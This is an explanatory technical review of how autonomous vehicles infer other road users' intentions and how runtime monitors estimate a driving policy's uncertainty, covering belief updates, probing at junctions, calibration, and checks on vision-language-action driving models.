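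If a vehicle puts the probability that an oncoming driver is yielding at 50%, and 80% of yielding drivers would brake but only 20% of other drivers would, then seeing the car brake raises that belief to 80%. A trait stays fixed, so p(z′ | z) is 1 when z′ = z and 0 otherwise, and evidence about it accumulates. Intentions can change, and if they do so with a probability of 5% per step, a belief of 99% falls to 94% before the next observation.

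The planner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward under this belief. If the penalty is 1 for waiting and 100 for turning in front of a driver who does not yield, going is better only when the belief in yielding is above 99%. With penalties like these, the decision depends on beliefs close to certainty, where errors are especially dangerous.

### What a following gap reveals

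*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2020) simulates an ego vehicle turning right at a T-intersection into dense traffic. Half the drivers on the main road were cautious and half aggressive. When they noticed the ego vehicle, they closed up on the car ahead, aiming for a fraction of the original gap chosen uniformly from 0.5 to 0.8 for cautious drivers and 0.4 to 0.7 for aggressive ones. If the ego vehicle moved into their lane, cautious drivers would yield and aggressive drivers would ignore it.

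Both ranges are 0.3 wide, so the probability density is 1/0.3 = 3.33 inside them and zero outside. Starting from 50/50 and ignoring measurement errors, one observed gap gives:

| Gap, as a share of the original | Density if cautious | Density if aggressive | Belief that the driver is cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 3.33 | 0% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 50% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 3.33 | 0 | 100% |

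Two thirds of either driver's gaps fall between 0.5 and 0.7, where an observation does not change the belief. If observations were independent, the belief would still be 50/50 after three observations in 30% of cases and after five in 13%. Real gaps are not independent, however. A driver who keeps the same gap gives the ego vehicle the same evidence at every time step, so for two thirds of such drivers the belief would never change.

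The sharp edges of the ranges cause another problem. If a small measurement error turns a cautious driver's 0.51 into 0.49, the probability that the driver is cautious drops to zero, and under Bayes' rule no later observation can raise it. Practical systems use distributions with tails, so that no single observation is conclusive.

Ma and colleagues trained one network to estimate each driver's type and another to drive. During training, the driving network received the true types, which the simulator knows. With the separate estimator, the success rate rose by 140% for one network design and by 70% for another. The best combination still completed only about 30% of its turns, mostly because the traffic left no safe opening and the vehicle waited until time ran out.

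### Evidence that appears only when the ego vehicle moves

In Zhu, Qi and colleagues' *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), cautious and aggressive drivers behave identically until the ego vehicle is close ahead of them in the neighbouring lane. A cautious driver then aims to go slower than the ego vehicle, which opens a gap, while an aggressive driver aims to go faster, which closes it. Once the ego vehicle is ahead of them in their own lane, both types follow it by the same rule. A planner that stays away therefore can't learn a driver's type, because everything it observes is equally likely for both.

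The planner considers a tree of possible reactions and updates its belief about the other driver along each branch. A small movement towards the lane can then be worthwhile because it reveals the driver's type early enough to affect later decisions. In a simulated roundabout, the ego vehicle edges towards the outer lane, takes the exit if the other driver yields, and otherwise drives another lap. A left turn has no similar fallback. If the ego vehicle has already entered the oncoming lane when it detects that the driver is aggressive, it may have to stop there.

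The T-intersection model shows the same difficulty. Its ego vehicle can choose target speeds of 0, 0.5 or 3 metres per second, and cautious drivers yield if it approaches the centre of their lane at more than 0.5. Creeping forward at 0.5 may therefore reveal no more about whether a driver is cautious than the gaps do. On average, the gaps remove a third of the one bit of uncertainty. Moving in at 3 metres per second can remove all of it, but only once the vehicle has exposed itself to a collision.

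Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, explicitly reward actions that should reduce the entropy of the belief, and add a limit on risk. For each way the other driver might move, the planner simulates many futures, averages the cost of the worst ones (the worst ten of 200 at a 5% setting), and looks for actions that keep this average below a threshold. In simulated merges and junctions without signals, their planner succeeded more often and finished sooner than the methods they compared it with. But the simulated futures, including the worst ones, come from the same assumed behaviours that the planner is uncertain about, so they will not include a driver who fails to notice the ego vehicle unless one of those behaviours does.

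Probing can also change the intention it is supposed to reveal, as when a creeping car prompts a waiting pedestrian to step out. And if the ego vehicle moves far enough into the lane, even an aggressive driver will brake to avoid a crash, so braking is weak evidence of caution. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) assumes that people do not adapt and identifies this as an assumption to relax. Drivers who meet probing cars every day might learn that these cars back off when nobody yields.

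A less intrusive option is to slow down and wait for evidence. *CogDrive* (2025) gives an example in which an ego vehicle approaches an urban junction at 3.2 metres per second while an oncoming car travels at 2.8. The ego vehicle brakes gently, at 0.9 metres per second squared, until the other car seems likely to yield, then speeds up and crosses. This works when the other driver gives a sign without prompting, but the aggressive and cautious drivers in Zhu and colleagues' model never do.

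### Where the driver model comes from

Every belief update needs a model of what each type of driver would do. Engineers can write this model by hand. A common choice is the *Intelligent Driver Model*, which sets a driver's acceleration to

$$a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{g^*}{g}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here v is the current speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, g the gap to the car ahead, a the maximum acceleration, and δ an exponent. The desired gap g* grows with the driver's preferred time gap and with the closing speed. Each parameter has a clear meaning, and the model needs little or no training data. Some traits are hard to see because their effect depends on traffic. On an empty road, the last term almost vanishes, so two drivers with the same desired speed look alike even if one prefers a time gap of one second and the other two seconds.

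Jin and colleagues use models of this kind for following a lane and changing lanes. For each possible intention, their program keeps a set of candidate driving styles, simulates them forward and favours those that match the observed movement. It then raises the probability of the intentions whose candidates best predicted that movement.

A network can instead learn its own description of drivers. In Morton and Kochenderfer's *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior* (2017), an encoder condenses a stretch of driving into two numbers, and a second network uses them to predict what the driver does next. The training data came from 33 simulated cars on an oval track, with four types of driver: passive, aggressive, tailgating and speeding. The encoder was not given the number of types, but it placed them in largely separate regions. The model predicted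 speeds better than two networks without an explicit latent state. But Morton and Kochenderfer could name the regions only because they had created the four types. Encodings of real drivers may not form separate groups, and a developer would have no labels for interpreting them.

Some recent planners do not use named traits. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) takes its belief from the paths and probabilities produced by a trajectory predictor such as QCNet, so the belief has the calibration problems of any predictor. *DriveMind* (2026) assigns weights to hypotheses written in ordinary language. In one example with poor visibility and a pedestrian whose movements are uncertain, the weight on slowing down reaches 0.99. The paper leaves stronger calibration to future work, so there is no basis yet for reading that weight as a 99% probability. It attributes the planner's failures mainly to late belief updates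 and insufficient visual evidence.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates a reward function that would explain a driver's choices, such as how the driver weighs speed against comfort and distance. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) infers a separate function for each driver. These preferences may carry over to a new junction where the recorded movements would not fit, but only if the function describes what the driver actually wants, which behaviour alone cannot establish.

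### What knowing drivers' internal states is worth

Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, measured how much a planner could gain from knowing other drivers' traits. In their simulations, the ego vehicle had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway. The other drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model and a lane-change rule, with settings that ranged from timid to aggressive. One planner knew every driver's exact settings, and another assumed that every driver was average. The researchers ran 500 simulations of each planner for each of several trade-offs between speed and hard braking.

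When both planners caused on average 0.5 hard-braking events per trip, the all-knowing planner reached its lane 9 seconds sooner, a 50% reduction. When both took 10 seconds, the all-knowing planner caused 0.4 fewer hard-braking events, also a reduction of about half.

Two other planners had to infer each driver's settings with a *particle filter*, which keeps many candidate drivers and favours those whose simulated movement matches the real driver's. One planned as if the best candidate were correct, and the other planned with all the candidates, weighted by how likely each was. Their gains depended on whether the drivers' traits were correlated. When fast drivers also followed closely and refused to yield, the planners could infer every trait from speed, and both matched the planner that knew the settings. When the traits were unrelated, planning with all the candidates closed about half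 the gap between assuming average drivers and knowing the settings, while planning with the best candidate was hardly better than assuming average drivers.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) gave the vehicle 1,000 metres to make its three lane changes and ran 5,000 simulations per setting. They counted a trip as unsafe if any car braked harder than 4 metres per second squared or slowed below 15 metres per second. Compared with simpler planners, planning with the full belief typically halved the rate of unsafe trips or raised the success rate by 50%. A planner that treated drivers' differences as fresh random noise at every step was safe but reached the lane at most 80% of the time, because its plans did not account for learning about the drivers.

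An intermediate method, *QMDP*, accounts for current uncertainty but assumes it will vanish after the next step, so it gives no value to actions that only gather information. It did almost as well as the full method in some settings, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute to the task not requiring the vehicle to sacrifice performance for information. The result may not hold for a left turn, where the ego vehicle might have to move to find out who will yield.

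These experiments measure the value of inference under favorable conditions. The simulated drivers obey the same equations as the planner's model, sensors measure positions and speeds perfectly, and the rules make collisions impossible. Sunberg and Kochenderfer also point out that their drivers have no changing intentions. In a city, speed is probably a poorer clue to the other traits than on a freeway, because signals, queues and speed limits constrain every driver's speed.

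### Successors in city traffic

Jin and colleagues tested their planner on city scenes from nuPlan, in simulations where other vehicles react to the ego vehicle. The planner collided in 0.81% of 1,118 regular scenes and 4.41% of 272 difficult ones, compared with 2.15% and 4.78% for PDM, the winner of the 2023 nuPlan competition. The planner's rates fall to 0% and 1.47% without the collisions caused by simulated pedestrians who kept walking regardless of the ego vehicle. The test shows little about whether the planner can infer a pedestrian's intentions, because these pedestrians had none that depended on the ego vehicle.

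On 100 longer scenes recorded in Shanghai, a version that planned only for the most likely behaviour collided in 2% of runs, while the full planner had no collisions. This is the most direct evidence here that keeping several hypotheses helps in cities, but the whole difference could come from two scenes.

Research on pedestrians mostly treats crossing as a yes-or-no prediction. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) has a typical setup, in which the model uses 0.53 seconds of a pedestrian's behaviour to predict whether they will cross one to two seconds later. The two most popular datasets are JAAD, with 346 short clips, and PIE, which is larger but was recorded entirely in Toronto in clear weather.

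On the full JAAD data, a model in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) is right 91% of the time. Most pedestrians in such data do not cross, so this accuracy overstates how well the model predicts crossings. It missed 22% of the pedestrians who crossed, and 26% of the crossings it predicted did not happen. An earlier model missed only 17%, but 58% of the crossings it predicted did not happen, which the paper links to training on data with equal numbers of crossers and non-crossers.

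Some of these models also estimate their own uncertainty. In *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measure how far each case lies from the training data. Leaving out the most unusual 20% of cases raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The measure may detect unfamiliar pedestrians, but it hardly helps identify wrong forecasts.

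### Different causes, same movement

When an oncoming car does not slow down, its driver may be aggressive and expect the ego vehicle to wait, or may be distracted and unaware of it. A planner should treat the two differently because an aggressive but attentive driver will probably brake to avoid a crash, while a distracted one may not.

Suppose the ego vehicle's belief about another driver starts at 50% cautious, 30% aggressive and 20% distracted. At each step, a cautious driver fails to brake with probability 0.2 and the other two with probability 0.9. After three steps without braking, the belief is 1% cautious, 59% aggressive and 40% distracted. The ratio of aggressive to distracted, which matters most to the planner, is still three to two. It comes entirely from the prior, and watching the car longer would not change it. To distinguish the two, the ego vehicle would need a different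 kind of evidence, such as a view of the driver's face or the driver's response to a movement that only attentive drivers react to.

Theorists call this a failure of *identifiability*. Inferred reward functions are an extreme case, because infinitely many of them can fit the same behaviour, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. A function that gives every action the same reward makes any driving optimal, and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which driving is optimal. The popular maximum-entropy method and its competitors each use a mathematical principle to choose one function, which need not match the driver's true preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these methods as different rules for choosing among equally good fits.

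When a model leaves out something that affects behavior, its effect can also end up in the learned reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that this can happen with a person's beliefs and constraints. Suppose a driver failed to yield because a parked van hid the ego vehicle. A model that omitted the van would learn a reward that gives little weight to other road users, and would wrongly predict that the same driver would fail to yield with a clear view.

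### Drivers outside the assumed types

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the types in the model, even if none of them is right. Suppose the model predicts that cautious drivers slow down at 1 metre per second squared and aggressive ones speed up at the same rate, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A distracted driver who fits neither type and has not seen the ego vehicle coasts, slowing at a steady 0.2. Each observation is slightly closer to the cautious pattern and multiplies the odds of "cautious" by about 1.5. At ten observations a second, the probability of "cautious" rises from 50% to 98% within one second, and the planner predicts that the driver will yield.

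The planner is overconfident partly because it counts nearly identical observations as independent. If it treated the whole second as one observation, the belief would rise only to 60%. Adding the missing type helps more, although a developer can add only types that somebody has thought of. With a third type that does not react (zero average acceleration and the same spread) and equal starting probabilities, the planner would assign 95% to "not reacting" and 5% to "cautious" after the ten observations.

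A more general safeguard is to estimate how well the model fits the person. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) adds a number β that is high if people closely follow the goals the model assigns to them and low otherwise. The robot updates its belief about β by Bayes' rule, and about ten candidate values are enough. In one experiment, a person left the expected route to avoid a spill that the model did not include. In such a case, the robot should lower its estimate of β and predict a wider range of movements instead of inferring a goal that explains the detour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) estimates β and the person's preferences together.

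Inferring traits and intentions takes time, and a vehicle may have little of it at a junction. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) calculates how long a robot needs to notice that its model is wrong, and finds that an optimistic starting belief makes the error harder to notice. If the robot starts 99% sure of its model and each observation is twice as likely under the alternative that the model is wrong, it needs seven observations to reach even odds.

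Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested planners on drivers whose traits varied up to twice as much as the planners assumed, and performance fell considerably. When the drivers varied less than assumed, performance barely fell. A developer should therefore assume a wider range of drivers than the data suggest. This easier remedy is only partial, because it protects against people who are more extreme than expected but not against people whose behavior the equations cannot represent.

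### Testing beliefs without recorded intentions

A tester needs to know the true latent states to check whether beliefs held with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Ma and colleagues knew these states only because their simulator assigned them. DeCastro and colleagues note that large driving datasets often contain no direct measure of drivers' traits, and that most ordinary trips do not reveal differences between individuals. Their method combines many examples from the same identified driver, whereas a robotaxi usually sees an oncoming driver once, for a few seconds.

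Researchers therefore tend to infer the label from what happened next. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) credits PIE with separating the intention to cross from the act of crossing. This is an improvement because a pedestrian may want to cross but wait for a car to pass. But an annotator who doesn't ask the pedestrian can only judge the intention from the video. At the left turn, an oncoming driver may be willing to yield, but if the ego vehicle never starts to turn, the driver goes straight on and the recording doesn't show that willingness.

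The August 2026 lane-change study by Kılınç and colleagues tests beliefs against labels of this kind. In its highway recordings, a driver "intends" to change lanes if a lane change follows within a set time, which is four seconds in the main tests. A driver who wants to change lanes but finds no gap counts as intending to stay. The belief covers three intentions: keep lane, change left and change right. The program updates it up to 25 times a second with the formula given earlier, using transition probabilities taken from the data and either the normal mixture or the decision trees for the likelihood.

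Updating the belief over time made it steadier. With decision trees, the predicted intention flipped about a third less often than with a similar classifier that processed the same 0.4 seconds of data all at once, and accuracy was about the same. When the sensors lost all information for a while, a longer memory raised the normal mixture's accuracy from about 65% to 85%. However, smoothing out brief noise can also make the belief slow to reflect a real change of intention.

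The three calibrators that improved the simpler "change or stay" forecasts also reduced the calibration error when Kılınç and colleagues scored the three intentions separately:

| Belief | Normal mixture | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.067 | 0.037 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| Beta calibration | 0.046 | 0.029 |
| Venn-ABERS | 0.038 | 0.035 |

Venn-ABERS barely helped the decision trees here, so a calibrator that works for "change or stay" may not work equally well for each direction.

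Some of this success may come from detecting lane changes that had already begun, since a car's sideways drift reveals a lane change before the car crosses the line. The normal mixture was 91.0% accurate with four measurements of the car's own speed and acceleration. Adding twelve measurements of the surrounding traffic lowered its accuracy to 89.8%, partly because such mixtures are hard to fit to many measurements. The decision trees benefited from the traffic measurements, mainly for longer forecasts, but their accuracy still fell from 99.5% at one second to 89.2% at six. Yielding may be harder to predict, because an oncoming driver who is about to yield may show no sign of it until the ego vehicle moves.

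The recordings come from highways in daytime and sunny weather, with no pedestrians, signals or crossing traffic. Yielding also lacks the clear label that a lane change provides. No ego vehicle acted on the beliefs, so the results do not show whether the beliefs stay calibrated once other drivers react to the ego vehicle. To check this at a city junction, a tester would have to record the belief before the ego vehicle moves, let the vehicle act, and compare the belief with the outcome separately for waiting, creeping and going.

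## Does the driving policy recognise situations it cannot handle?

The ego vehicle can correctly forecast what other road users will do and still turn at the wrong moment, because its training may not have prepared its policy for the junction. Researchers estimate the uncertainty from such gaps in training in several ways, and in simulation the estimates rank scenes by difficulty quite well. They work less well as alarms, because a monitor that catches nearly every failure also interrupts many turns that would have gone fine. Some failures also come without warning because the policy assigns high confidence to the wrong action.

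### Four warning signals

Disagreement about the next action is one sign that the policy may be unable to handle a situation. The program runs several versions of the policy, such as the members of an ensemble, on the same scene. If some would brake and others would accelerate, the training data did not determine which action to take.

The versions can also disagree about the *expected return*, the total reward a policy is expected to collect from now on. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to collect rewards, for example for reaching a destination without a collision. It often trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the expected return. Five versions might all choose to creep forward at the left turn but disagree about how well the turn will end, with their critics estimating the return at 45, 44, 42, 9 and −20.

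Measuring the distance between the current scene and the training data takes only one policy. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, compare the policy's internal representation of a scene with its representations of the training examples. With a single example at distance d, and leaving out a small correction, their score is

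$$u = 1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

where ℓ sets how far an example's influence reaches. The score is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at distance ℓ and 0.98 at twice that distance. In tests on simulated robot arms, computing it was up to 50 times faster than scoring with an ensemble. But Keller and colleagues point out that unfamiliarity does not imply failure. A junction decorated for a festival may be unfamiliar and easy, while a left turn through dense traffic may be familiar and hard.

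A learned failure detector predicts failures directly. Developers train it on runs labelled as successes or failures, so it needs examples of failure and may miss kinds it was not trained on. Its probabilities also need calibrating. *Temporal Multimodal Probabilistic Transformers for Safety Monitoring in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Ahmed, Roza and Mata, 2025) compares 24 versions of a monitor that forecasts how far a simulated car will stray from its lane. The uncalibrated versions made sharper forecasts but were overconfident when wrong.

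Some policies also report their own confidence score. *HiST-VLA* (2026) generates a path as a series of tokens and scores it by the geometric mean of the highest probability the network assigned at each step. Like other outputs of a single network, such a score may stay high in an unfamiliar scene.

### What an alarm is worth

After an alarm, the vehicle can slow down, stop, switch to a simpler backup planner or ask a remote operator for help. Waiting a little longer before the left turn does almost no harm, but once the vehicle is halfway across the oncoming lane, stopping may be the most dangerous option, and a remote operator may not have time to answer.

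When failures are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose one turn in 1,000 would end in a collision, and a monitor catches 95% of these while raising false alarms in 5% of the others. In 100,000 turns, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, and misses five collisions. That may be acceptable if each alarm makes the car wait briefly behind the line, but false alarms that stop the car in the junction could cause collisions.

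*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that brakes the car to a stop whenever its uncertainty exceeds the 90th percentile of the values from a validation set. The tests used simulated junctions without signals. In fairly dense traffic, the share of successful runs rose from 74% to 76%, a small change given the standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs. A second version of the policy reached 71% with the rule, while its best configuration without the rule reached 73%. The rule uses aleatoric uncertainty, so it reacts to risky traffic rather than to gaps in training.

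Correctly raising an alarm does not always prevent a failure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 simulated failures that a monitor did not prevent. The vehicle activated its fallback in all 30, but the fallback was not good enough for the vehicle to recover.

### Ranking hard scenes in self-play

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed recent test, and shares several authors with the work on the evidential predictor described earlier. It uses a policy's uncertainty to make its training harder. Each simulated scene contains 32 road users ("agents"), all controlled by the same network. Half of them only try to reach their goals safely. The other half also earn a reward for raising the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours. The reward depends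 on the change in uncertainty, because otherwise these probing agents could earn it by staying near neighbours that were already uncertain.

The program runs the network five times with dropout on and computes

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(V_k-\bar V)^2} \;+\; \left[H(\bar\pi)-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}H(\pi_k)\right]$$

Here V_k is the expected return in pass k, and π_k gives the probabilities of 91 possible actions (seven accelerations combined with 13 steering angles). A bar marks an average over the passes. The first term measures disagreement about the return, and the second is the mutual information for the action. The first term grows with the scale of the rewards, while the number of passes caps the second, so their balance is partly arbitrary.

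After training, all agents drive normally. On 10,000 held-out scenes from Waymo's public data, the results were:

| Outcome | Trained with probing agents | Ordinary self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a collision | 99.41% | 99.29% |
| Collided | 2.25% | 1.92% |
| Left the road | 1.13% | 0.87% |
| Did not finish | 0.20% | 0.24% |

The new policy has the better headline score but collides more often. The first two rows add up to more than 100% in both columns, so they cannot be shares of the same runs, and the headline score evidently leaves out some collisions. Marvi and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to failed attempts to reach the goal rather than reckless driving, but a developer would still have to treat them as collisions.

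As a test of the uncertainty measure itself, about 113,000 agents from these scenes were sorted by uncertainty into ten equal groups. In the least uncertain group, 1.01% collided, left the road or did not finish. In the most uncertain group, 14.96% did, 14.8 times as many. The failure rate rose steadily from group to group, so the measure clearly ranks difficulty.

The uncertainty ranking would be much less useful as an alarm. About 85% of the most uncertain tenth of agents had no failure, so an alarm for all of them would usually be false. If the rates in the table apply to these agents, about 3.6% of all agents failed, and the most uncertain tenth accounts for only about two fifths of those failures. The ranking also covers whole runs, so it does not show whether uncertainty rose early enough for the car to brake.

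Marvi and colleagues also converted uncertainty into a probability of failure, using a logistic function fitted on 1,000 training scenes. On the held-out scenes, the expected calibration error (ECE) of these probabilities was 1.4 percentage points, more than a third of the 3.6% average failure rate. A constant forecast can also have a low ECE, so the ranking is the stronger result.

Neither result shows that the measure works among human drivers, because every agent in the test ran the same policy. The held-out scenes also came from the same dataset as the training scenes. The researchers tested the policy on nuPlan and Argoverse 2 without retraining, and it scored higher than ordinary self-play on both (99.1% against 98.0%, and 82.4% against 78.0%). The other road users in those tests replayed recorded movements. The tests also measured only how well the policy drove, not whether its uncertainty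 still predicted failure. An unfamiliar city could make the policy fail more often without making it more uncertain.

The reward also leaves out traffic rules such as right of way. If the ego vehicle cuts off an oncoming car without touching it, the test does not count this as a failure.

The trained policy runs once per decision with dropout off, so it does not compute uncertainty while driving. Uncertainty only influences its training. To monitor uncertainty at runtime, a developer would have to add extra passes with dropout on and test the result on the road. For now, the evidence best supports using the measure offline to find hard scenes for further training and testing.

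### A safety constraint that follows uncertainty

Besides raising a yes-or-no alarm, a vehicle can become more cautious by degrees. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this at simulated junctions without signals, including dense unprotected left turns. Five critics each predict a distribution of returns and average its worst quarter. The program combines the disagreement between these averages (epistemic uncertainty) and the average variance within the worst quarter (aleatoric uncertainty) into a total, σ.

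A *control barrier function* then corrects the policy's action if it would bring the car too close to something. Let h be the squared distance to another car minus the squared minimum distance, so that h is negative when the cars are too close. Slightly simplified, the action must satisfy

$$\Delta h + \hat{w} + \delta(\sigma) + \lambda h \;\ge\; 0$$

Δh is the predicted change in h over the next step, ŵ is a learned correction for errors in that prediction, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The term δ(σ) falls as uncertainty grows. If h is 40, λ is 0.1 and ŵ is 0, then without the uncertainty term h may fall by at most 4 in one step. With δ = 6, it may fall by up to 10. With δ = −6, it must rise by at least 2, so the car has to back away from the conflict.

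Li and colleagues make δ positive whenever σ is below the 95th percentile of its usual range. The uncertainty term therefore loosens the constraint most of the time and tightens it only in the most uncertain 5% of situations. At h = 0, a positive δ allows the distance to fall below the minimum. A confident policy thus has less protection, which is dangerous if the confidence is mistaken.

In the dense left turns, with ranges covering two versions of the constraint, the outcomes were:

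| Method | Completed the turn | Collision or other violation | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 83.3% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Fixed constraint | 8.5–9.1% | 3.4–7.6% | 83.5–88.1% |
| Backup policy above a risk threshold | 36.9% | 15.8% | 47.3% |
| Constraint adjusted by uncertainty | 86.3–87.1% | 7.9–8.8% | 4.1–5.8% |

The adjusted constraint roughly halved violations compared with no constraint, without freezing the car. But the comparison does not include a constraint loosened by a constant amount. Some of the improvement over the fixed constraint may come from the loosening alone, so the table doesn't show how much the uncertainty estimate contributes.

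The test of unfamiliar situations is also limited. The left turns use denser traffic than the standard test, and the simulated drivers follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model. In a separate example, three crashed cars block the junction. Uncertainty rises sharply as the ego vehicle approaches them, and the vehicle brakes, creeps around them and completes the turn. This is encouraging but comes from a single scene. Li and colleagues use total uncertainty throughout, so the rise may reflect risky traffic as well as unfamiliarity.

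### Checking the scene and the plan

*REDOUBT*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), checks separately whether a scene is unfamiliar and whether the planned path looks unsafe, and accepts a plan only if it passes both. A dense left turn may be familiar but still lead to a collision, and a planner may assign high confidence to a path in a type of scene it was never trained on.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is called *out-of-distribution detection*. REDOUBT does this with *flow matching*, a method for learning a gradual transformation from a simple distribution into a complicated one, in this case the distribution of the planner's internal representations of familiar scenes. For a new scene, REDOUBT runs the transformation backwards to calculate how probable the representation is, and marks the scene as unfamiliar if the probability is low.

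A second network estimates the chance that the planned path leads to a collision or leaves the road. To label its training data, the program covers the car with circles of radius R and measures the distance d from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle. If d is less than R, the penalty is e^(R−d) − 1, which is 0.65 for an overlap of half a metre and 1.72 for one metre. The program labels a plan unsafe if its average penalty exceeds a threshold. REDOUBT then combines each check with the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

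The researchers tested it with four planners on nuPlan, which sorts its scenes into 73 types. They treated the more common half of the types, with 95% of the data, as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. A standard measure for such tests is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the averages in simulations where other road users react:

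| What the check should detect | AUROC | Error rate at a 95% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes | 0.82 | Accepting 95% of familiar scenes also lets through 61% of unfamiliar ones |
| At-fault collisions | 0.76 | Catching 95% of collisions flags 58% of collision-free runs |
| Leaving the road | 0.79 | Catching 95% of departures flags 53% of runs that stay on it |

REDOUBT did better than the methods it was compared with, but these error rates are far too high for an alarm that stops the car. In the earlier example with one collision per 1,000 turns, a monitor with the rates in the second row would raise about 58,000 false alarms in 100,000 turns.

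REDOUBT's headline figure is that it catches 90.5% of potentially unsafe cases, but these include every unfamiliar scene, even those the planner drove through without a violation. Familiar scenes with a violation contribute only 1.2 percentage points to the 90.5%. The figure also does not count false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. The unfamiliar scenes are rare types from the same dataset, so the test does not cover a new city.

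### Driving policies that state their reasons

A *vision-language-action* (VLA) policy starts from a network trained on images and text and learns to output actions. Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia with 10 billion parameters, writes a short reason for its next manoeuvre and then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Running an ensemble of such large models would take a lot of computing power, so researchers look for warning signs in a single model.

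The stated reason allows a new kind of check, in which a monitor compares it with the path. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 of Alpamayo's reasons by hand and judged 50 unreliable. Most of those 50 misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. Reasons for following another car were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, compared with only three of eight for yielding and six of 13 for finding a gap. The last two samples are small, but an unprotected left turn requires both yielding and finding a gap.

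Among the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that did not match. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 matching ones (3%). A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, but even with people judging the mismatches, 19 of the 26 alarms would have been false. Yu and colleagues also built automatic monitors. Their best design had an F1 score of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on which language model was the judge. The F1 score accounts for both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. They did not connect the monitor to a fallback, and a vehicle would have no person on board to discard the unreliable reasons first.

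A stated reason may also have little to do with how the model chose its path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports one test in which changing the camera image changed Alpamayo's explanation but left the path almost the same. Other work cited by Yu and colleagues finds that Alpamayo's reasoning does influence its actions. Both findings can be true in different scenes, and a monitor would need to detect which applies.

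*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) goes further and steers Alpamayo's reasoning during the drive. In a subset of clips where the unsteered model strayed far from the recorded path, collisions fell from 15.33% to 10.67%, consistent with a drop from 46 to 32 in 300 clips. Over all 888 clips, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, so they must have risen slightly outside the subset.

*AlpaSafe* (2026) uses Alpamayo's internal state, rather than its written reason, to predict the risk of a collision or of leaving the road for each of eight candidate paths. On 525 scenes, it chose safer paths than Alpamayo's default rule or random choice. The test used stored outcomes for fixed paths, so it did not include replanning as traffic changes.

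*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a separate model the front camera image with the planned path drawn on it. The model outputs "safe", "unsafe" or both, and conformal prediction limits the chance of missing an unsafe path to a rate the developer chooses. As with other split conformal methods, this guarantee does not cover unfamiliar situations, where a monitor is most needed. A model's confidence may not reveal such situations either. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that a model's accuracy and the reliability of its confidence do not always change together when camera images are corrupted.

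### What robot arms add

Some of the most careful tests of VLA monitors use robot arms handling household objects, mostly in simulation, and show how thresholds behave when the task changes. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set limits on false alarms and on late or missed alarms. On familiar tasks, the limits held whenever the method could certify them. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs, though this was far better than the 0% to 21% for competing methods.

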